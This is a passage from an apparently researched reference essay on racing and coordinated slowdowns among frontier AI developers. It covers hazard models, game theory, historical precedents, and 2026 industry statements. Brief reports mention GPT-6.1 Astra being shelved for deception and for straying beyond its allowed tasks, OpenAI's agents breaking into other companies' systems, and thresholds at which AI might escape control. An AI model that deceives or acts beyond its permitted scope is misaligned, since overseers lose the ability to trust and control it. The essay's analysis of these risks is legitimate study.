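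Gan next defines the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe may occur given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's account, using a capable model adds some hazard every month, and training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds some with every step up in capability. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

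Delay therefore exposes the companies to each level of danger for longer, but they know more about safety when they reach it. In Gan's baseline the second effect is larger. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period and converts the total, H, into a probability of catastrophe with the formula 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent. Three quarters of H comes from the last three months.

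Finally, one company wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving earlier improves a company's odds. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three arrive together. A catastrophe at any company destroys everything all three have.

Gan then calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce H for a company to accept it. With N companies, the required reduction is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In the baseline this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. A common rule that slowed all three companies together would be worthwhile if it reduced H by only 0.0025 a month, because one of them would still win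 the prize and whoever set the rule would count all the danger. A racing company needs a reduction 33 times as large, mostly because delaying alone lowers its odds of winning the prize.

The three racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule that is best for them jointly would leave capability research only 0.06 percent of computing power. Under that rule, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, they would take 30 months and the chance would be 47 percent.

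### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens if one company slows down and the other two respond in their own interest.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one company restrained | Chance if the same limit bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
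| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that almost completely stops its capability research achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that would come from applying the same limit to everyone. Most of this comes from removing its own share of the hazard. Gan's figures imply that if its two rivals carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61 percent. The rivals also slow down, which lowers the chance by another four percentage points.

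The rivals slow down because each now has one serious competitor for the prize instead of two, but this result is fragile. Gan finds that when one company makes a small cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the companies' value, and speed up if it is small. The model's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases. A voluntary promise by all three companies to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, the accord that companies signed at the White House in September, which sets no limit on speed, does not slow the race in the model.

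The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model shows how far a common rule would depart from such a race if the other assumptions hold, but it is therefore not evidence that companies are racing this hard.

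The results depend heavily on some of those assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, so the gain shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the race would take 36 months, the common rule lengthens it to 84. With two companies instead of three, the race takes about 28 months and the risk is 53 percent, while with four it takes less than 15 months and the risk is 81 percent. Halving the advantage of a head start lengthens the race to 29 months. If the race would take less than about 13 months, no setting of the contest makes companies choose the research share that Gan assumed.

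The model depends most on the assumption that time makes AI safer. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, delay would only prolong the exposure, so a racing company would not slow down and a common rule would not require it to. Someone who thinks alignment research is making no progress, or that it needs stronger models to study, should expect less from a pause than Gan does.

Gan also leaves out some benefits that a careful company would count on. The modeled company keeps its safety share at 5 percent, so the computing power it takes from capability research goes to customers. It cannot publish a safety method that makes its rivals' models less dangerous, or persuade a government to act. It also faces no risk of losing its best researchers to a rival. These omissions could make the 27 percent figure too low or too high, but it is hard to see how correcting any of them would bring one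 company close to the effect of a common rule.

### When one mistaken developer is enough

Some dangers arise even if only one company goes ahead. For example, once a company publishes the weights of a model that can design a virus, nobody can recall them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which several well-meaning parties each judge whether to take a step that any of them could take alone. The party most likely to act is the one that most overestimates the benefits, so the group acts more often than it should, even if nobody is reckless.

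Suppose five developers consider a dangerous step, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent, so there is a 67 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. A majority vote among the same five would approve the step only 6 percent of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg similarly recommend that a party that finds itself alone in wanting to act treat the others' reluctance as evidence that it has made a mistake.

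A developer that resolves never to take such a step lowers the chance that anyone does from 67 to 59 percent. If its absence makes the prize more tempting to the other four, and each one's chance of erring rises from 20 to 25 percent, the overall chance rises to 68 percent. If its refusal alarms them and their error rate falls to 15 percent, the overall chance drops to 48 percent. How rivals interpret a refusal can therefore matter more than the refusal itself, which is a reason to explain it publicly.

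Developers use similar tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. A test that misses a danger at one company will probably miss it at the others. If each developer had a 20 percent chance of going ahead by mistake and their errors coincided completely, the chance that at least one would go ahead would also be 20 percent. But competition adds to the risk, because the first company to release gives the rest a reason to follow.

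The same reasoning applies to caution. If any one developer could stop all the others, five developers, each with an independent 20 percent chance of a false alarm, would block a safe step 67 percent of the time. A company that holds back alone can't stop the others, so its mistakes do less harm than a mistaken release does.

### GPT-2, a rehearsal in 2019

OpenAI tried holding back in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. It withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published a much smaller version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

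Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced that he had built a replica and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent Brown University graduates, published their own version of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Leahy's restraint therefore made little difference, much as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg would predict.

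OpenAI gained about six months before somebody else released a model comparable to GPT-2. It used the time to study misuse with outside researchers, and by November it had found no strong evidence of misuse. That was good news about GPT-2, but it also helped critics who had called the warning hype. The episode showed that a company could release a model in stages. It is weak evidence about slowing development, because OpenAI kept building larger models and published GPT-3 the next year.

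### Claude Mythos and the use of a short delay

Anthropic faced a more serious version of the problem in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but let selected companies use it to find and fix flaws in their systems.

A short delay can be very useful when there is a definite job to finish. Suppose a model can find 1,000 serious software flaws, and engineers can fix 300 a month. If criminals get a similar model after one month, 700 flaws remain, but if they get one after three months, only 100 do. By withholding its model for those three months, the company would prevent most of the harm even though its rivals caught up. But nobody knows how much alignment work remains, so the company can't tell whether three months would be enough to complete a tenth of it or almost none.

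OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July, about three months after Anthropic's announcement. Breaking into a company's systems is a different task from finding old flaws in common software, so the comparison is inexact, but by then at least one competitor clearly had models capable of serious attacks.

Mythos Preview also helped Anthropic persuade people. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that it "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved beyond doubt that AI models matter to national strategy. He says many policymakers have become more open to action and other AI companies are coming round to positions Anthropic had long held. The model's dangerous ability probably did more to change their minds than the decision to withhold the model. But withholding it let Anthropic publicise that ability without making it available to everyone.

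### GPT-6.1 Astra and what came next

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

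No rival had agreed to wait when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. The model scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. By November 17, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI reported that the two companies' newest models were roughly tied.

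OpenAI withheld a finished model, lost first place on one index, and drew level about a week later. We can't tell from these dates whether OpenAI lost revenue, because customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra and nobody knows how GPT-6.1 would have compared with Fable 5.2.

Even so, the case counts against the idea that a company has to release whatever it builds to survive. It is weaker evidence about whether a company could pause for a year, because OpenAI held back one product while working on the next, and the public record does not show how much that slowed its research, if at all.

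### What Anthropic's own measures slow down

The measures Anthropic announced in November 2026 come closer to limiting development. They include the six-week pretraining delay, the 14-day wait and the pause in general releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

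Pausing general release does little to slow research, and embedded evaluators don't slow it either unless the company acts on what they find. Delaying internal deployment can slow research, because Anthropic's researchers rely heavily on its models, but the effect depends on the length of the delay and how much better the new model is than the one they already use.

That also limits what the 14-day wait can do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic would no longer be able to stop its AI from taking control. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and Häggström calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

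Even 84 days is an overestimate, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that research stops during each wait, when Anthropic can keep using its previous model. If each new model makes research 20 percent faster, Anthropic loses only about 2.3 days of progress by using the old one for two weeks, or 14 days over six generations. If each new model doubles the speed of research, it loses 7 days per generation and 42 in total. The wait slows progress more as AI contributes more to research, which is when Anthropic would most need a delay, but the effect is still small. Amodei calls the two-week wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. The 60 to 90 days he recommends for all developers would have four to six times the effect.

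The pretraining delay is longer, moving the start from November to at least January. Anthropic says this let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. However, its chip supply presumably kept growing. If that supply doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, Anthropic would have about 17 percent more computing power after six weeks, and a three-month training run could take about two weeks less. The net delay would be roughly four weeks.

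These measures limit speed a little, and Anthropic adopted them without waiting for anyone else. A six-week delay could easily use up Anthropic's lead, but it is far shorter than the more than four years that Gan's common rule adds. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, but that is poor evidence of what the delay will cost the company.

### The argument over staying at the frontier

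In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a long argument about these choices with his essay *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that a company which thinks it may be building something catastrophic should stop at once, whatever its rivals do, and that its worried employees should resign. Alexander favours a global pause but doubts it will happen. He wants to preserve a fallback in which the most safety-minded companies stay ahead and use their lead to make their AI safe before a less careful rival catches up. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as preferring first a mutual pause that includes governments, then a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

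Staying ahead has practical advantages. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. OpenAI's promise to admit embedded evaluators may be one such improvement. Safety research may also require frontier models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the two usual reasons: results from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. But a company that pauses keeps the models it already has, so it would lose this research advantage only gradually.

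A developer that keeps building needs considerable influence over its rivals to justify the danger it adds. Suppose Alder's AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and Birch's has an independent 20 percent chance. If both build, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28 percent. If Alder quits, the chance is 20 percent. Alder therefore makes the world safer by staying only if its example, published research or lobbying cuts Birch's risk to below about 11 percent. If Alder's own risk is only 2 percent, cutting Birch's to about 18 percent is enough.

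The case for staying in the race is therefore strongest for a company that is much safer than its rivals. The ambiguous evidence cannot establish whether a company is that safe, and the company has a strong incentive to overestimate its own safety. A careful company that develops advanced AI first might also prevent a catastrophe that a rival would otherwise cause, for instance by using its AI to strengthen everyone's defences. Amodei relies partly on this argument, writing that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools against carelessly built ones.

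Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that every side can reason this way. He finds Alexander's fallback almost the same as openly nationalistic calls to win the race, because both plans assume that we are the good guys and so should get there first. He would judge a strategy by what happens if everybody adopts it. If five companies each believe they are the careful one, all five speed up. A 2023 essay in Time makes a similar point with a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by walking, but one person decides to sprint, expecting to do it more carefully than someone else would.

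Amodei denies that his "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits in a footnote that the approach works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz emphasizes this admission because a company that can set an example from second place has less need to race for first. But others may not copy a company that is too far behind.

Some critics consider the calculation irrelevant. Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) has no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that a company which takes on that responsibility must also do everything in its power "to *change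 the circumstances*". Outsiders can check this, because a company that stays at the frontier for influence should be able to show what it has used that influence for, including when doing so was bad for business. If it always finds that now is the wrong time to give up any of its lead, it is using the argument for influence as an excuse.

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes depend on the fallback if it doesn't. But he expects reasonable versions of stopping and speaking out to help the fallback too. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes a partial, reversible pause in which one frontier company halts capability research on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others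 do not follow.

A time limit can make pausing alone worthwhile even when a rival is much less likely to join. Suppose Alder, a cautious developer, would gain 10 units if its pause led its rival Birch to join. If Birch didn't join, Alder would lose 8 units from an open-ended pause but only 1.5 from a one-month trial. The open-ended pause is worthwhile only if Birch is at least about 44 percent likely to join, while the trial is worthwhile at about 13 percent. The trial may be less persuasive, though, because Birch can wait for the month to end.

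Irving favours the conditional version but does not think companies would always accept it more readily than a plain pause. To know whether to resume, Alder's managers would have to decide whether Birch was really slowing down, stalling until the month ran out, or quietly training its next model. The evidence about Birch would also be ambiguous, and Irving observes that companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence.

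## Persuading rival companies to slow down together

Whether Birch joins Alder's pause depends on how dangerous Birch thinks the technology is and what it expects Alder to do when the month ends. Reassurance can stop a company that races only because it fears its rival will, but not one that would race anyway.

### Two games that look the same from outside

In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, a company races even if it is sure its rival will stop. In a stag hunt, it stops if it is sure its rival will stop too, and races if it isn't. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, while anyone who leaves can catch a hare alone.

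Suppose Alder and Birch would each earn 6 by holding back together. If no catastrophe happened, a company that raced alone would earn 8 and leave its rival with 2, and two racing companies would earn 4 each. Suppose also that any racing, by one company or both, brings the same chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If both companies put that chance at 10 percent, they expect to earn the following, with Alder's figure first:

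| Danger of 10% | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 6, 6 | 1.8, 7.2 |
| Alder races | 7.2, 1.8 | 3.6, 3.6 |

Birch does better by racing whether Alder holds back (7.2 against 6) or races (3.6 against 1.8), and Alder is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the scores that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave to two racing countries. Both companies race and end up with 3.6, when they could have had 6 by both holding back. No assurance from Alder will change that, because Birch does better by racing even if it believes Alder will hold back.

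If both companies put the danger at 40 percent, the figures become:

| Danger of 40% | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder holds back | 6, 6 | 1.2, 4.8 |
| Alder races | 4.8, 1.2 | 2.4, 2.4 |

Now Birch prefers to hold back if Alder does (6 against 4.8). It still races if Alder races (2.4 against 1.2), because holding back would give up earnings without removing the danger. The change in the companies' belief about the danger is enough to turn the game into a stag hunt. With these earnings, Birch starts to prefer holding back alongside Alder once the believed chance of disaster passes 25 percent.

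When the danger is above 25 percent, the companies still have to trust each other, but they need less trust as the danger grows. At 30 percent, Birch holds back only if it thinks Alder is at least 78 percent likely to do the same. At 40 percent it needs 50 percent confidence, and at 60 percent only 22 percent. It is harder to be confident that everyone will hold back when there are several rivals. If Birch had four, each 90 percent likely to hold back independently of the rest, the chance that all four would do so would be only 66 percent.

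The companies may also disagree about the danger. If Alder puts the risk at 40 percent and Birch puts it at 10, Birch races whatever Alder does. Alder can foresee this, so it races too, although it would gladly have stopped if Birch had done the same. A warning helps only if it raises Birch's estimate above 25 percent and Alder knows that it has. Alder's 3 odd runs, with their likelihood ratio of 3, would raise Birch's estimate from 10 percent to exactly 25, and Birch would then hold back only if it were certain that Alder would too.

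A larger industry makes the prisoner's dilemma more likely. Suppose there are five companies, and each adds 5 percentage points to the risk by racing. If the other four hold back, the fifth faces a 5 percent risk if it races, and its expected payoff is 7.6, compared with 6 if it also holds back. Racing would be free riding, which means benefiting from the others' restraint without sharing in it. All five could agree that a 25 percent risk is intolerable, and each could still prefer to race while the others hold back.

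### When two companies can pace themselves

These tables show a single choice, but real companies watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two companies that can each choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable company stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means the two advance together along the threshold, at speed g.

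A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises, so if both race, profits grow at α − β. In the simplest version, the hazard does not depend on how far the leader is above the threshold, and the size of the hazard determines which behaviors are stable, meaning that neither company could gain by changing course alone.

| Hazard | What is stable |
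|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two companies get from racing together instead of pacing together. When the hazard is below this cutoff, either company would gain by breaking away, and they face no dilemma because both expect more profit from a race. The losers are the people outside the companies whom a disaster would harm.

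The middle range of danger resembles a stag hunt. Both companies would be better off if they both slowed down, but both will race if each expects the other to. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

This is more hopeful than Gan's model, in which companies would not keep a voluntary promise to develop at a common pace. The results differ because each company in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see the other speed up and respond by racing permanently. That threat is enough to sustain a common pace whenever the companies do better by keeping to it than by racing together.

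However, the model's pacing strategy requires the leading company to slow down while its rival races to catch up, after which the two go on together. If the leader's capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and too long at risk. A company that asks for pacing late may therefore find that no leader is still willing to slow down. Even a small loss can prevent a slowdown. In one example, a leader that expects its rival to race regardless would be only about 1.5 percent worse off if it slowed until the rival caught up, but it still prefers to race.

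In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar demand of the leader. He suggested that the developer with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard said that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one and take the lead. Still, the proposal is a fair test of whether a leader wants to slow the field or stay in front. Howard pointed out that Anthropic was doing the opposite of what he suggested, though Howard himself opposes slowing down.

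### Why a company in doubt may race

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard. The following example, calculated for this reference from their formulas, shows what can happen when a company doesn't know it.

Suppose α − β is 0.2, the safety speed g is 0.5, and the discount rate r, at which future profits lose value, is 0.25 a year. Joint pacing is then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.25 − 0.1) ≈ 6.67 years of current profit. If the hazard is λ, joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ) years of current profit.

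| Yearly hazard | Value of racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 6.67 |
| 10% | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 11% | 6.25 | 6.67 |
| 20% | 4 | 6.67 |

A company that was certain of the hazard would want to slow down jointly with its rivals whenever the hazard was above 10 percent. If the company instead thinks hazards of 2 percent and 20 percent are equally likely, racing is worth 14.3 in the first case and 4 in the second, or about 9.1 on average, so it races. Yet the average hazard is 11 percent, and a company that was certain of 11 percent would prefer to slow down jointly.

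This is because the two possible mistakes are unequal. Compared with pacing, racing loses the company 2.7 if the hazard is 20 percent and gains it 7.6 if the hazard is 2 percent. The company would have to be about 74 percent sure of the higher hazard before it preferred pacing. If it started at even odds, it would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, so a result like Alder's would be just enough. If it started out only 25 percent sure, it would need a ratio of about 8.6.

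The example assumes that the company makes one lasting choice, learns nothing afterwards and counts only its own profits, all of which favour racing. If both companies could instead pace while researchers measured the hazard, they could then choose the better course. This would be worth more than committing to a race in ignorance, provided the measurement took no more than about 2.9 years. Developers may therefore find it easier to agree on a pause to measure how dangerous their models are than on one that assumes they are dangerous.

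The company would also choose to pace, even without learning anything, if it treated a disaster as costing others about ten times its current yearly profit and weighed that loss equally with its own. A real catastrophe could cost far more than that. The company in the example races because most of the loss would fall on others, not because it misjudges the evidence.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

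In the basic model, each company sees the other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a developer can work for months with an AI system that nobody outside the company has seen. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay, L, between building a capability and deploying it publicly. A company that breaks an understanding to slow down can then race in secret for a period L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out.

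With the numbers above, suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1. At a known hazard of 11 percent, pacing survives only if neither company can hide its progress for more than about 1.4 years. At 10.5 percent, the limit is about eight months. Even brief secrecy can therefore undo pacing when the hazard barely justifies it. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 15 percent here, pacing can survive any period of secrecy.

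Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. But the evaluators would have to tell rivals both how fast the company was moving and whether it was following its own safety rules. A company might agree to have its safety compliance reported but refuse to reveal its speed.

### Experiments on catastrophes with an uncertain threshold

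Economists have tested how people behave when a group must cooperate to avoid a disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten. Each student had 11 euros to spend on up to twenty poker chips, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at 1 euro each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, every member lost 15 euros, partly from a separate 20 euros that they couldn't spend on chips. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

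When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between 10 and 20 euros, all 10 groups avoided it. When the threshold could be from 100 to 200 chips, no group avoided it, whether or not the students knew the size of the loss. Average purchases fell from more than 150 chips to fewer than 80, though the average proposed target rose to about 166.

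With a known threshold of 150, a fair share is 15 chips and costs 6 euros. A student who expects the others to buy their shares will lose 15 euros by not buying one. With a threshold between 100 and 200, the group needs 200 chips to be safe, or 20 each. A student who leaves out the ten expensive chips saves 10 euros and loses only 2 euros on average, 1.50 from a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of disaster and 50 cents in forgone payments. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

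Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range in a later study with 500 students, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Their theory predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range was wider than about 15.8 chips. A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves 95 cents, after subtracting the payment that chip would have brought. Leaving it out also raises the player's expected loss, by 1.50 euros if the range is 10 chips wide but by only 75 cents if it is 20 chips wide.

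| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The students became less honest as their incentive to cooperate weakened. A pledge to slow down may likewise reflect how clear the danger is more than the character of whoever makes it.

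The capability level at which AI would escape control is a threshold of this kind, and Anthropic's trouble deciding whether its models had crossed much narrower thresholds suggests that the range is wide. A developer may therefore persuade rivals better by narrowing that range than by describing the disaster more vividly. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, though, a loss of more than 95 euros instead of 15 would have made cooperation stable even with a threshold range of 100 to 200. Rivals who expected extinction might cooperate despite a very uncertain threshold, but a company that counts only its own losses can't lose more than the whole company.

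A warning that narrows the uncertainty about a threshold seems to help groups cooperate somewhat. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute money towards a threshold over ten rounds. When the threshold was known to be $120, 9 of 10 groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only 3 of 10 contributed $120, the average value. Some groups learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Of those told it was $84 to $156, 4 of 10 contributed $120, and of those told it was $108 to $132, 7 of 10 did. The improvement from 3 groups to 7 is encouraging but not statistically significant with so few groups.

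These players knew how likely each possible threshold was. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation suffered particularly badly when players did not know this, which is closer to the position of AI developers. Early signals that others were willing to contribute helped players cooperate. The players were students, and a handful of executives who deal with one another for years may find it easier to build trust than ten strangers do, though the executives also have far more to gain by cheating.

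### Physicists in 1939, biologists in 1974

Scientists have twice tried to hold back a whole field over a danger they could not yet prove. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had feared since the early 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could produce a bomb. After news of the discovery of uranium fission spread in January 1939, he asked other physicists to stop publishing results that might help Nazi Germany. Enrico Fermi's first reply was "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976).

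Fermi and Szilard were both trying to be careful, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. By mid-March, the evidence still had not settled the matter. Experiments at Columbia University suggested that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible.

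Szilard's group nevertheless won over most of the people it needed. Fermi agreed to delay a paper when outvoted. Leading British physicists offered support, a rival group in Washington promised to withhold its results, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that secrecy would work. The group also found a way to reduce what each laboratory would lose. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would wait to print them.

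Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused because they believed in open science and feared that if they waited, somebody else would publish first and they would lose funding for work on nuclear power. Weart adds that they found it hard to believe everyone would keep to such a pact, since as far as they knew only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting it. Fermi had written to Joliot in February about competing experiments without mentioning secrecy. The French also doubted that laboratories in four countries could share papers privately and keep them from Germany. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account, attributes the refusal to a letter that had already appeared in print. After the refusal, the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information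 office.

A rival developer today would have much the same reasons as Joliot. Some of his concerned the danger, which seemed distant, but most concerned what others would do. Weart suggests that a message from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have seemed more plausible. Voluntary censorship did become fairly complete more than a year later, after war had broken out, and by then physicists were withholding discoveries that led much more directly to the bomb. They were therefore able to agree eventually, but not in 1939, when the evidence was still ambiguous.

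Biologists did better in 1974, when they had just learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July, a group led by Paul Berg published a letter calling for a voluntary halt to experiments that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance they lacked, or link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The letter also called for a conference to assess the risks. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique.

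Colleagues abroad heard about the recommendations before publication. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a workshop in Belgium that May where an American biologist outlined them and the audience generally agreed. The conference, held at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, refined the ban and partly lifted it, as *Trust in Science* recounts.

The biologists asked for less than Szilard did. They wanted to delay two types of experiment and hold a meeting to reconsider. Leading figures made the request, including some whose own work it would delay. There was also no industry built on the technique yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company based on it, only in 1976. Szilard asked laboratories to keep working but hide their results, when war was close and industrial nuclear power was a prospect.

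AI developers in 2026 share one of the biologists' advantages, because the people calling for restraint lead the field. But their commercial stakes and international rivalry are much closer to those the physicists faced. A general request to slow down is also harder to follow than the 1974 letter, which listed specific experiments, so a biologist could tell whether a planned experiment was covered.

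### From OpenAI's June statements to the July letter

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause AI development. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, the company wanted developers to be able to verify that rivals had really slowed, so that nobody could use a joint slowdown to get ahead in secret. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which said that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that decisions about pace should not be left to any one company.

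OpenAI came closer to replying on June 8, though it did not name Anthropic. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) supported an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed. They also named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

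A company in a stag hunt would behave this way, racing for now but willing to stop if a trustworthy body made everyone stop. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could have written the same essay, because praising an organisation that doesn't exist commits the company to nothing.

On July 28, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company faced intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world deliberately pace automated AI development. By September it had 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

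The open letter from frontier lab employees made a modest request and did not ask any company to slow down at the time, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they did not want a pause. Nate Soares thought the letter still understated the danger, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Mowshowitz considered it about as explicit as a letter could be while attracting so many important signatories.

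Signing the letter was cheap talk in one respect, since OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but cheap talk can work in a stag hunt, where each company mainly needs to know what the others believe. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. Before July, an OpenAI executive might have privately worried about the pace while assuming that nobody at Meta did.

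Support was uneven, however. Mowshowitz reproduces an early count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX was notably absent. Anthropic's higher share could mean that its staff are more worried or that they felt more comfortable signing. Either way, rivals could learn less from the letter about the companies whose restraint was most in doubt.

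### What the chief executives agreed in September

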